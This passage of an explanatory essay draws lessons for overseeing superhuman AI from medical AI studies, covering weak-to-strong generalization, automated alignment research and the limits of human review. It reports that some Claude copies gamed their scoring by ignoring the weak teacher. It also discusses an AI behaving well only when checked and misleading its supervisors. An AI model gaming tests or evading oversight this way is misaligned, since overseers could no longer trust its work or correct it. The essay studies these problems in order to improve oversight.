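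Yin and colleagues also used rule-outs to improve AI systems. A program tried different ways of organising a language model's work and kept those that scored well on the rule-outs. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, including one that involves sorting medical abstracts by disease. They tried two ways of scoring the rule-outs and reported the better one, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

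No doctors took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the rule-outs from the answer keys, so they were all correct. Real specialists would sometimes rule out the right answer, and an AI that had chosen it would lose credit. The table shows what happens with four options if 5% of rule-outs are wrong and the AI's errors are unrelated to the specialists'.

| AI's true accuracy | Estimate with correct rule-outs | Estimate with 5% wrong |
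|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 61% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% |

The better the AI, the more the formula underestimates it, which is a serious drawback in a method meant for AI that exceeds every expert. An error rate of 5% is quite plausible, because it would arise if specialists missed about one in six of the cases in their own field, and the retina specialists who graded photographs for Google individually missed more than that. Asking two specialists from the same field about some of the cases would at least show how often they disagree.

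### Learning from a weaker teacher

Experts who are less accurate than an AI may still be able to train it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with a small language model in place of the human teacher. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success as the share of the gap between the two models that the student recovered:

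gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct answers would have taken the student to 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half of the gap between the two. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

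Google's system for diabetic eye disease matched specialists after learning mostly from graders with less training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out mathematical bounds on the errors of a student model that learns from a weaker teacher. The bounds show that the student's success depends on how accurate and well calibrated the teacher is, and that too much training makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes.

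Later results are much better, at least on small models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, which they hadn't developed it for. But *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that when one of the top methods was tried on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, the improvement was half a point and could have been due to chance.

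Some copies of Claude also tried to get around the task. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. They also scored each method using the correct answers. People supervising an AI that is better than every expert would not have those answers.

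Medical archives could make these experiments more realistic. Burns and colleagues warn that a small model's mistakes may differ from human ones, and that human mistakes may be easier for future AI to imitate. Researchers could train a model on ordinary radiologists' verdicts, which contain real human mistakes, and test it against later cancer diagnoses.

### How far the lessons carry over

The oversight failures found in medicine are likely to carry over to other kinds of AI. Radiologists have years of training and a well-defined question to answer, yet in experiments they gave the AI's good advice too little weight and missed cancers it had not marked. People who supervise AI on vaguer tasks probably won't do better. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants answering mostly non-medical questions also failed to improve on an AI that was right three quarters of the time.

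The statistical problems also arise outside medicine. If an AI company investigates only the AI-written code that a reviewer finds suspicious, verification bias will make its reviewers look better than they are, just as it does with strict arbiters. The company would also need to check a random sample of approved code thoroughly.

There is less reason to expect methods that work in medicine to work elsewhere. An MRI scan or a biopsy can often show whether the AI's flag was right, but there is no such test for a business strategy or a plan for making future AI safe. But some general AI tasks are easier to check than a mammogram. A computer can run a program against tests or verify a mathematical proof, often within minutes, and researchers can give an AI the same problem a hundred times. Supervision will be hardest when the AI's work can't be checked in either way.

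Medicine also has many similar patients, so a clean record on 500 acne prescriptions is evidence about the next one. When an AI redesigns a company's whole training process for the first time, a clean record on 500 small code changes is much weaker evidence. If one mistake could do irreversible damage, an error rate of 0.6% would be far too high anyway.

The amount of work to review is another difference. Screening programmes can have a person look at every disputed mammogram, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), who cite these figures in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of code is likely to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They also found no documented case of a leading AI company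 using the oversight methods from the research literature in production.

One proposal is for independent auditors to pick pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody can explain a piece, its development stops until somebody can. These audits would detect when people had approved work they didn't understand, which approval rates can't show. But people can understand work and still judge it wrongly, as g-AMIE's overseers did when their edits made diagnoses worse, so a company would also need to check some of the work by its results.

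The most important difference may be that a mammogram-reading AI has no reason to mislead the people who check it. A more general AI could learn to behave well whenever it recognised that it was being checked, and a random sample would show nothing about the rest of its work. Recchia and colleagues point out that many of their successful participants caught the chatbot contradicting itself, a method that would not work on an AI that misled them consistently. The copies of Claude that tried to game their scores show that this concern isn't purely theoretical. It may apply to medicine too, because newer medical systems such as g-AMIE run on general-purpose language models.

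Medical researchers could safely imitate a misleading AI, as Pesapane and colleagues did in Milan by secretly altering some of an AI's recommendations. A harder test would use archived mammograms with known outcomes and select the false recommendations that ordinary radiologists find most convincing. If a supervision method still caught most of them, that would be some evidence that it could work against an AI trying to deceive its supervisors. There would be little reason to trust a method with harder tasks if it failed when trained specialists had only a single yes-or-no question to answer.
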